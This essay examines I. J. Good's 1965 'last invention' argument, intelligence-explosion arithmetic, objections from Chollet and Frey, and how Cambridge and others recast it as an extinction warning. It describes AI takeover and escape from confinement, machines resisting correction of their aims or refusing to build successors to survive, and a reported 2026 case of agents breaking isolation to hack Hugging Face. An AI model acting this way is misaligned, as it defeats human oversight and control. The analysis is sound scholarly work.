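# The "last invention" claim and changing expectations of artificial general intelligence since deep learning

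## The claim that AI could be the last human invention

The last-invention claim is that a machine cleverer than people would do all further inventing. The argument is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than every person at intellectual work would also be better than every person at designing machines. That machine, rather than human engineers, would then design its successors and, in time, new medicines, materials and weapons.

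The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the claim its best-known wording in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. For decades, it was discussed mostly by computer scientists and science-fiction writers. In 2012, when deep learning began to win over AI researchers, a group at Cambridge used Good's phrase in a warning about human extinction. ChatGPT brought the argument to the general public from late 2022. Machines designing machines was no longer only a thought experiment by September 2026, when Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now produce most of the code inside the companies that build them.

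### Promise and warning

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The word "need" means that people could still invent things but would not have to. In the promise version of the claim, machines supply what people want, and people invent, if at all, as a hobby. Good believed in the promise strongly enough to open his chapter by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

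Put "will" where Good had "need", and the sentence predicts that people will stop inventing whether they like it or not. The warning version supplies a reason: machines have taken control, or humans are extinct. The changed wording appears in the University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012), which announced plans for a centre to study extinction-level risks. In the University of Cambridge text the machine is the last invention that mankind "will ever make", and the condition about docility has gone. (The text also places Good's paper in *New Scientist*. It came out in a book series, *Advances in Computers*.)

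The omitted condition matters more than the changed verb, because Good promised an end to the need for invention only if people keep the machine under control. In that sentence, he did not say what would happen otherwise. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. People can therefore accept the same argument about machines designing machines but disagree about whether anybody can control the result.

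### The vocabulary

Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A network learning to recognise cats starts with random connection strengths and guesses whether a labelled photograph shows a cat. A training program then adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. After many rounds, the network can recognise cats in photographs it was not trained on, although no programmer has written rules for identifying them. Most AI progress since 2012 has come from this method.

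Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. A single system that could give tax advice, repair a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a competent professional, could reasonably count as AGI. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it only plays chess.

AGI has many definitions. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey from two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence alone. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a language model in 2023, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND,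 uses "AGI" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Such a system could still fail at some things people do well. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions speculation, including from Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. So one person can say that AGI has arrived and another that it is decades away, even if they agree on what today's machines can do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so.

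Survey researchers mostly ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The words "every" and "more cheaply" both make this standard harder to meet. For example, a robot plumber that did flawless work at three times a human plumber's price would not meet it.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Good's earlier term was "ultraintelligent machine". One example would be a machine that outperformed human experts in law, biology, military planning and persuasion by as much as a chess engine outperforms a grandmaster. The last-invention claim depends on machines close to this level, because machines that only equalled people would add to the number of inventors and still leave human inventors with something to contribute.

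Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a chain in which each system creates the next. The term covers both a system that rewrites its own files and one that builds a new system. For instance, an AI system finds a cheaper way to train neural networks, its developers use the method to train a better system, and that system finds an even cheaper way.

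An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine ability that results if a chain of AI systems, each building a better successor, speeds up. Chan and colleagues reserve the phrase for a dramatic acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion only if each successor arrives faster than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the first successor takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations then take just over 23 months, and any number would take less than 24. If every successor takes twelve months, five generations take five years. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the intervals lengthen and growth fades.

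Chan and colleagues list four things that could lengthen the intervals: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes, such as long training runs, that take time however capable the researcher is. They think AI could overcome these obstacles, but they call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the phrase less strictly, defining it as each generation arriving faster and better than the last, which results in exponential growth. But a quantity that doubles every year also grows exponentially, even though its doubling time stays the same, so it helps to check whether a writer means exponential growth or growth in which the intervals shorten.

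Takeover means machines gaining lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. It requires neither robots nor malice. If AI systems ran a country's banks, power grid and communications, resisted every attempt to switch them off, and nobody could force them to stop, that would be a takeover. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues rightly treat the case as a failure of containment, but it was not a takeover because the agents gained no lasting control over human affairs.

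### Whether, when, and what then

People who talk about ultraintelligent machines usually expect that such a machine is possible, that it will come by roughly some date, and that certain things will follow. Good expressed all three expectations in one sentence when he judged it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make. The century ended without one, which rules out his date but does not settle whether anybody can build the machine or what would happen afterwards.

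Vinge more clearly separated the questions of whether greater-than-human intelligence was possible, when it would arrive, and what would follow. He called its arrival the "Singularity" and allowed that it might never come if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against thinking machines, were right. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought it could lead to human extinction or a golden age. He also described a disagreement with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were possible and near, but he argued that people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would eventually find a way out.

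A person can also change one expectation about AI and keep the others. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with human-level intelligence by 2010. Ten years later he had moved that timeline (the usual word for an estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive) to 2040, but he still expected machines to overtake people and to be far beyond human intelligence by 2050.

Readers can learn little from a report that someone has "changed their mind about AI" unless they know which expectation changed. A researcher who has long believed that superintelligence could kill everyone will sound far more alarmed if she now expects it in five years instead of fifty, even though her view of the danger is the same. Someone can also become convinced that superintelligence is coming and still doubt the last-invention claim, or at least the versions that predict rapid progress. Chan and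 colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes researchers as divided on what is possible, when it might happen and what the risks are.

### How talk about the future acts on the present

Expectations also matter regardless of their accuracy, because a statement about what a technology will do can draw money, people and rules towards it long before the technology does anything. Sociologists have built a small field around this observation. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars from sociology, economics and innovation studies, formed in 2002, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. *A Sociology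 of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at how people use the future to gather resources now.

Brown and Michael studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, where expectations shaped funding, lobbying and the membership of a regulatory committee before any product existed. In the early 1990s, new genetic methods seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher told Brown and Michael that a large pharmaceutical company saw a market for its immunosuppressive drugs, "so a lot of money went in". Kidney patients' associations lobbied hard for the work. A regulator recalled that his committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone assumed the future lay in whole organs rather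 than brain cells.

Then researchers got past the first immune barrier and found others. So an expectation can attract everything a technology needs without making it succeed. Brown and Michael recognize a weakness in this evidence. It comes from interviews with people looking back after the disappointment, and people tend to revise their accounts of what they once expected to fit what happened.

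They also borrow a pattern from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People closest to the laboratory work are keenly aware of its uncertainties, while people who only use the results are surer of them. A scientist who also raises money complicates this pattern, because she is cautious in the laboratory but makes strong claims about the same work to investors. Many of the best-known forecasts about AGI come from people who run AI companies, so it is fair to ask in which role they are speaking.

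Two recent writers apply these ideas to AGI directly. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2024 and finds that both essays present AGI as inevitable and place the author's kind of firm at the centre of a good outcome. Barkett grants that this close reading of two texts cannot establish whether audiences believed them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and argues that AGI promises keep attracting investment because they reach so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them. This explanation fits the vaguer promises well but not dated ones such as Vinge's 2030, which anyone can check when the year comes.

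Warnings also attract resources. The founders of the proposed Cambridge centre stressed how uncertain the danger was, and academics in science, policy, law and computing were already signing up as advisers when the university announced the centre. Either version of the claim could still be true, even if people profit from the prediction or build careers on the warning.

### What would show that expectations had shifted

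Dated forecasts are the most useful evidence, because no amount of delay can prove an undated claim such as "AGI is coming" wrong. When someone estimates the probability that a defined machine will exist by a given year, readers can compare that estimate with the person's earlier one and, eventually, with what happened.

Repeated polls show whether a whole group has moved, provided that the pollsters keep the question and the kind of respondent the same. The wording matters a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. In one survey of AI researchers from 2023, the median date for full automation of labour fell 69 years later than the median date for HLMI, although the two sound much alike. Anyone who compared last year's answer to one question with this year's answer to the other could "discover" a revolution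 in opinion that never took place. (Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, with human researchers checking and revising the text; the 69 years is plain subtraction from the survey's two medians.)

The share of all articles that mention human extinction alongside AI, counted the same way each year, would also show whether press attention has changed. A few memorable headlines are not enough to show this. Even the yearly share would not show whether beliefs have changed, since people read many claims they do not accept.

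Sarma and colleagues put more trust in a shift when surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all move in the same direction. That seems right, but the people behind all three read the same news and can all make the same mistake.

A single famous person's change of mind is weak evidence by comparison. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so one expert's view is a poor guide to another's. Selective news coverage weakens the evidence further. Among thousands of researchers, some will grow more worried in any given year and some less, and a prominent scientist who turns against his own life's work makes a better story than a colleague whose views have not changed. His reasons may be excellent, and they deserve an answer on their merits. He may also persuade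 others, which can be tested by asking researchers who were not in the news the same question before and after he changed his mind.

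## I. J. Good's 1965 argument and whether it holds

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, people feared that machines would take over. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a kind of life that was evolving faster than plants and animals, and he thought they might one day replace humans as the dominant species. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a society that destroyed most of its machines. Some reviewers thought he was making fun of Darwin, which he denied, and readers still disagree about how seriously he meant any of it. In his account, people create their own replacements by continually improving machines to make them more useful.

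The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked with Good on German naval codes during the Second World War, took up Butler's idea in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people would at some stage have to expect the machines to take control, and he mentioned *Erewhon*. By 1964 the fear was common enough to appear in the business press. Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune* magazine, that the idea of man-made devices destroying their makers had haunted the human race since its beginnings.

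Good added a way for machines to keep improving without human help. He had worked on the idea for years before the 1965 chapter, and he was in some ways franker in his earlier texts.

### The lecture, the essay and the chapter

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) discusses an "explosion" in machine design only on its last page. The paper is the text of a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, and most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good wrote that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one. After the explosion that followed, machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and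 that it "will depend on how the problem is handled by the machines". He recommended giving the machines the aim of serving human beings but did not say how to do so.

In the lecture, Good also suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it came close to a "critical size". If so, the world would pass almost at once from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that the date was twenty years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1988.

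Good described a route to an ultraintelligent machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected medicine to make large advances from one month to the next, while human scientists might have to "take a back seat". The machines would also have to give good political and economic advice, if only to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they had caused.

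Good wanted there to be eventually only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. He was at least partly joking, since he added, "Oracles of the world unite!" He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which is also the year his IBM estimate gives if the twenty years are taken at face value. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but allowed that it might have one, in which case the best hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses.

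In the 1965 chapter, which he first drafted in April 1963, Good was more careful about dates but no less ambitious. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might either give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

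He also predicted that the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, learn from reward and punishment much as a child does, and handle ordinary language with ease. These predictions look much more accurate today than any of his dates.

### "Survival" becomes "extinction"

Good thought too few people followed up the question of control. In 1982 he complained that people wrote little about ethical machines because the urgent drives out the important, a remark quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. By 1998 he had become much gloomier. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person but nobody read out at the ceremony. In it he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 chapter, said he had written it during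 the Cold War, and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

The note is known through the documentary film-maker James Barrat. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, he explains that Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy when he visited Virginia after Good's death. Barrat calls it a U-turn, which is a little strong, since Good had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier and had never treated control as guaranteed. The bigger change is in what he expected from rivalry between countries. In 1962 he expected it to end with the American and Russian machines joining up, but in 1998 he thought it would leave nobody able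 to prevent a takeover. The passage Barrat prints gives no further argument, so it is good evidence of what Good came to believe but weak evidence about whether he was right.

### The argument step by step

Good's reasoning in 1965 takes up only a few lines. Spread out, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
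2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need make,
6. provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

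The definition compares the machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time, and does not claim that such a machine is possible. Nobody designs a modern computer alone, so a machine could outclass every individual engineer and still fall short of ten thousand engineers with their software, suppliers and accumulated notes. Good answered this in the 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could communicate much faster than a human committee, which has to use speech, and could in effect act as one machine. A program can also be copied, so anyone with one ultraintelligent program and enough hardware can have a thousand of them, and the gap between one person and a whole profession may not last long. How long it lasts depends on the price of the hardware, and Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive.

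Designing machines is an intellectual activity, but designers also have to build prototypes, test them and wait for factories. Good knew this, and in the 1965 chapter he expected people to find the right design for the machine by "speculation, theory, and experiment". By his definition, the machine would be better than people at speculation, theory and choosing experiments, but that would not shorten an experiment that takes six months to run.

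A machine that could design its successor might not do so. Good mentioned a science-fiction story, which he did not name, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Ptak (2011) describes a story with a similar plot, Jackson Granholm's "Day of Reckoning", in which the operators of a computer called SUPERVAC ask it for the detailed design of its "superior successor", but there is no evidence that Good had this story in mind. Good's reply to the objection was that a selfish machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. This answer is incomplete. A machine that cared about keeping its present aims would have the same reason to avoid a drastic upgrade as to avoid a successor, since either might end up with different aims. But a machine without that attachment would design a successor when its owners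 asked, which is enough for Good's argument.

A machine that designs better than people may also be unable to design something better than itself. If human engineers have already come close to the best possible machine, a superior designer will reach the same limit sooner and stop there. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered whether people are not much more intelligent because a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, as a business or a country can be too large. He preferred the explanations that a larger head might make a person top-heavy and that smaller neurons might make their signals too noisy. Neither constraint need apply to a machine, so the limits on human brains give little reason to expect a limit for machines at the same level, although they do not show how far above it the limit lies.

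### The missing premise about returns

Even if Good is right that the machine would design a better one, which would design a better one again, an explosion does not follow unless each successor also takes less time to arrive than the last. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise about returns, meaning how much ability each round of work adds and how much harder the next round is.

Good assumed that additional intelligence is cheap once a machine is near the human level. He came closest to saying so when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if somebody could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent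 one for double the cost. His remark about the baby Newton makes the same assumption, and he gives little evidence for it in either text.

The philosopher David Chalmers later argued for this step more carefully. According to a summary of his paper, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, people will probably reach human-level AI by an extendable method, such as machine learning, and extending it should then produce AI above human level. A computer copy of a particular brain might be an exception, because people could know how to copy a brain without knowing how to improve it. This argument supports the step past human level without Good's guess about cost. For further increases in intelligence, Chalmers relied on Good's own argument, and he noted that it needs the premise that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence.

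How fast a machine could improve itself depends on how much harder each redesign is than the last. In a simple example, each redesign doubles the machine's ability, and the first takes 12 months. The time a redesign takes is its difficulty divided by the ability of the machine doing the work. If all redesigns are equally hard, the second takes 6 months and the third takes 3. If each is twice as hard as the one before, every redesign takes 12 months. If each is four times as hard, the second takes 24 months and the third takes 48.

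| Difficulty of each redesign compared with the last | Months taken by successive redesigns | Doublings completed in ten years | Ability after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | No limit; all fit within 24 months | No limit |
| Twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 | 1,024 times the start |
| Four times as hard | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | 3 | 8 times the start |

All three rows satisfy every premise Good stated. The machine is better than people at designing machines, it designs a better one, and the process repeats. But only the top row is an explosion in the strict sense, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. The middle row is steady doubling, which is still very fast. In the bottom row, the fourth doubling would not arrive until the fifteenth year, and people would have plenty of time to invent things in between.

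If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* redesigns take 12 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months. When *r* is below 1, this total never passes 12 ÷ (1 − *r*) for any *n*. If *r* is 0.9, the limit is 120 months, so even a true intelligence explosion could take most of a decade and look unremarkable in its early years.

The top row isn't literally realistic either, because by the twentieth redesign the machine would have about a minute to produce its successor, and no factory works that fast. Some physical step must set a minimum time for each redesign. Even if that minimum were a month, the machine's ability would double every month once it got there, growing 4,096-fold in a year, until it met some other limit.

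Good's argument does not justify his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the idea, claim only "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI through an intelligence explosion. They also avoid detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps can be improbable even if each step is likely. The same caution applies to Good's reasoning. If five independent steps each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 59 per cent.

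### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and known for the deep-learning library Keras, claimed in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (November 2017) that the returns on self-improvement are poor. One of his two main arguments is that a person's intelligence depends on their body, upbringing, tools, books and other people as well as their brain, and that most human problem-solving ability is stored in civilisation. He argued that no individual human can design something more intelligent than a human. Only a whole society building on centuries of work could do so, and a single clever machine would be limited in much the same way as a single clever person.

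The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later. His best point was that a chimpanzee raised among people, with the same books in the house, does not become an engineer. Engineers need human civilisation, but they also need a human brain, and a moderate biological difference separates the species that built that civilisation from a related species that did not. Chollet is right that a single machine cut off from civilisation would not undergo an intelligence explosion, but nobody plans to isolate one. A machine could read what people have written and use the tools they have made.

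Chollet's other argument is historical and harder to answer. Science already improves itself, he wrote, because discoveries lead to instruments and methods that make further discoveries easier, but this has not led to explosive progress. The number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially, while progress has, in his view, been roughly linear, because problems get harder and researchers in large communities spend more effort keeping up with one another. Computers have also helped design better computers for decades, and people still invent things.

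The usual reply is that the scientists themselves did not get cleverer; universities just added more people with the same kind of brain. In Good's loop, the research produces a better researcher, so every success directly improves the next round of work. This difference is real, but it does not prove that progress would speed up, as the redesign example shows. If Chollet's history means that each step takes twice the effort of the last, the result depends on how much each step improves the machine. If each step also doubles the machine's ability, every step takes the same time and ability doubles at a steady rate. If each step increases ability by only half, every redesign takes a third longer than the one before and progress slows down. Chollet's evidence is about the effort and provides almost no information about the gain in ability, because until recently no researcher was a machine.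 That gain cannot be deduced from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and researchers are now trying to measure it in AI systems that do AI research.

### Would it be the last invention?

An explosion in machine ability would not prove that people had made their last necessary invention. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, of the Oxford Internet Institute, disputed the inference from one to the other in a syndicated essay in March 2026, which Arab News published as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* and the Taipei Times also carried. He objected even while granting, for the sake of argument, that future systems will experiment and find solutions far beyond those of today's models.

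Frey argues that a good idea can still fail at any of the steps needed to put it to use, much as the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, even though its engines were excellent. An AGI might find a drug in an afternoon, but the drug helps nobody until someone has taken it through clinical trials, manufactured it at scale and persuaded a regulator to approve it. As machines take over the early stages, he argues, people move to the ones that remain.

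The arithmetic supports him. If a new drug takes ten years, and a machine can instantly do the research that fills eight of them, the drug still takes two years. A machine a thousand times cleverer at the research would not shorten that further. The same limit applies to Good's loop. If four fifths of every 12-month redesign became instant and the rest took as long as before, each redesign would take 2.4 months, and the intervals would stop shrinking.

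But five doublings a year is a 32-fold increase in ability every year, so a bottleneck of this size would rule out an explosion in the strict sense and still leave people far behind within a few years. The slow fifth could also get faster. A machine that is better than people at designing things could design quicker trials and better factories, and if it halved the remaining two years, the drug would arrive ten times faster than before. Some of that time can't be cut, because a trial that checks whether a drug is safe for five years takes five years. Even then, the nurse who gives the injections and the official who signs the approval are not inventing anything. Frey has shown that people may still have work to do and that progress may be slower than Good expected, but this objection gives little reason to think that people will still need to *invent*.

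His next objection is more relevant. AGI would make people unnecessary only if it outperformed people who are using AGI, which is a much higher standard than outperforming people alone. He argues that machines and people have different blind spots, so their combined judgement should be better than either's alone. His example is Go, in which an amateur found a way to beat the best programs in 2023, years after programs had surpassed the human champions.

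Good wrote in the 1965 chapter that until somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, perhaps the best intellectual work will come from people and machines in a very close relationship. He gave the example of chess, where the machine has speed and accuracy and the person has imagination. But he added that much of what looks like imagination in chess is routine to a master and could become routine for a machine. Chess later developed roughly as he suggested. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could do better than a computer alone, but the human partner had less to add as the programs improved.

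A person and a machine with different blind spots also do not necessarily make a useful partnership. Suppose the machine gets one yes-or-no question in a thousand wrong, the person gets one in ten wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine is right about 99 times in 100, so a person who overruled it on a hunch would make the results worse. She helps only if she can recognize the rare disagreements in which the machine is wrong, as the Go amateur could after using other people's research to look for a weakness. Frey's objection is therefore strong against AGI in his sense, a model that can perform any cognitive task but may be fragile in unusual cases. Good was talking about a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, and spotting unusual cases is one of them. Frey could answer that no such machine will exist because intelligence is not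 a single quantity, and he does say that more of it does not simply replace less. That would be a good reason to doubt that the definition applies to anything, but it would not refute Good's inference from the definition.

Frey's remaining objection is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his methods from a blueprint. The know-how was in the order of the work, the tools and the small fixes that people on the shop floor made every day. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for the same reason. An associate editor of the 1962 volume had raised a similar doubt in a note beneath Good's essay, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they get clues from experiences that cannot be translated into machine language. (The field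 that the editor had in mind was psychical research.)

Good recognised that people can have skills they cannot explain. He told the IBM audience that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, a very intelligent boy, could not explain how he swam. People can also recognise a face without being able to draw it. Good took this as a reason to build machines that learn by practice, so that nobody would first have to describe the skill. In the 1965 chapter, he thought that the machine would be easier to educate if it were something of a robot. Deep learning, which needs no written rules, supports his case for learning by practice to some extent.

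Frey anticipates a reply of this sort in its crudest form, which is to record the missing knowledge by putting sensors, cameras and microphones everywhere. He answers that workers who are being watched may not share what they know, that European privacy and AI law would not allow surveillance on such a scale, and that much human judgement may be impossible to digitise anyway. These are serious obstacles to copying what people already know, but they matter less to a machine that acquires its own know-how. The foreign delegations could not get Ford's methods from paper, and Ford's workers had themselves worked them out by making cars. A machine that ran a factory could do the same, and a privacy law that protects workers would hardly apply to a factory without workers. The machine would need good enough robots and time to make mistakes, so this objection, like the one about bottlenecks, is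 a better argument for delay than for a permanent human role.

### The condition about docility

Good made his claim conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. As Barrat points out, he did not assume they would already know. But people need this advice most before they switch the machine on, and they can get it only afterwards. They also have to trust it. If the machine is already docile, its advice is welcome but no longer urgent, and if it is not, it has a reason to give bad advice.

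People could check the advice instead of trusting it, and a good answer is often easier to check than to find. In the 1962 essay Good gave an example of a machine doing better than its programmers. A program had to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal, and did so by showing that the triangle is congruent with its own mirror image, BOA. The programmers would not have thought of this proof, according to Good, but anybody who has done school geometry can see that it is correct. If advice about controlling a superior intelligence were as easy to check, his condition would be fairly easy to meet, but the advice might instead be a plan whose flaws only a superior intelligence could see.

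Even then, checking would not be enough if several countries were building such machines, because a government might ignore sound advice for fear of falling behind. In 1962 Good left this problem to the United Nations and the machines' good sense, but by 1998 he no longer believed anyone would solve it.

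## Cambridge, Barrat and Bostrom turn the claim into a warning, 2012 to 2015

Few people saw the 1998 note in which Good replaced "survival" with "extinction". Most readers knew his argument from the 1965 text or from someone else's version of it. Between 2012 and 2015, the University of Cambridge, the film-maker James Barrat, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several famous scientists presented the argument to a wide public as a warning, each changing it slightly.

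### The sentence before 2012

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, quotes Good's whole sentence, including the condition about docility. Just below it, Vinge quoted the sentence in which Good gave his twentieth-century date for the machine and called it the last invention people need make, without the condition. Good had therefore once left the condition out himself, and anyone copying from Vinge could use either version.

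Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of the runaway. He added an argument about competition that is missing from Good's famous passage. Even if every government feared superhuman machines, he wrote, each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival. This second argument works only if safety rules greatly reduce a machine's ability, and Vinge gave no reason to think they must.

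Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was hopeful. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* as a prophecy that people and machines would merge. If they did, the last-invention claim would be much less threatening, since the inventors would still be people of a sort.

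The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on the threat. Its paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but does not use his phrase about the last invention. The paper dismisses robot rebellions as science fiction and warns instead that a superintelligent machine might have other uses for scarce resources that people need, such as energy. Such a machine could wipe people out without disliking them, much as a builder destroys an ants' nest.

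The institute's proposed remedy was "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay the same while it improves itself. Yudkowsky and his co-authors used the example of Gandhi to explain why motives might stay the same. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. A machine with good aims should likewise refuse changes that would spoil them. But the same reasoning applies to a machine with bad aims, which would refuse to have them corrected, and Bostrom later built much of his case on this.

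### The Cambridge announcement

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, which the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled that he had heard such worries before, but never from anyone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Price was about to become a professor at Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, and the three planned the centre together.

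The University of Cambridge dates its announcement of the centre to 25 November 2012. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), an Associated Press report from the same day, says the university planned to launch the centre in 2013. The centre's entry in REF 2021, the British government's assessment of university research, dates its founding to November 2012, so some accounts treat the announcement as the founding.

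In its announcement, the University of Cambridge put quotation marks around "last invention" but not "will ever make", so strictly speaking it did not misquote Good, though most readers would still take the whole phrase as his. The announcement also reverses his argument, because Good inferred the last invention from the explosion, whereas here the last invention leads to the explosion.

The announcement does include a sentence that most people leave out, in which Good tied "the survival of man" to building the machine early. The writer then asks whether technology will bring that survival or end the human race, but omits Good's condition about control. This makes Good look like an optimist whom the new centre has to correct, although he had raised the same doubt himself.

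Others copied the new wording. CSER put a shortened version of the announcement on its own website, and Afflictor used the altered phrase in the headline of a blog post, *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make*. Both repeat the mistake about *New Scientist*, which shows they took the sentence from the university and not from Good's chapter.

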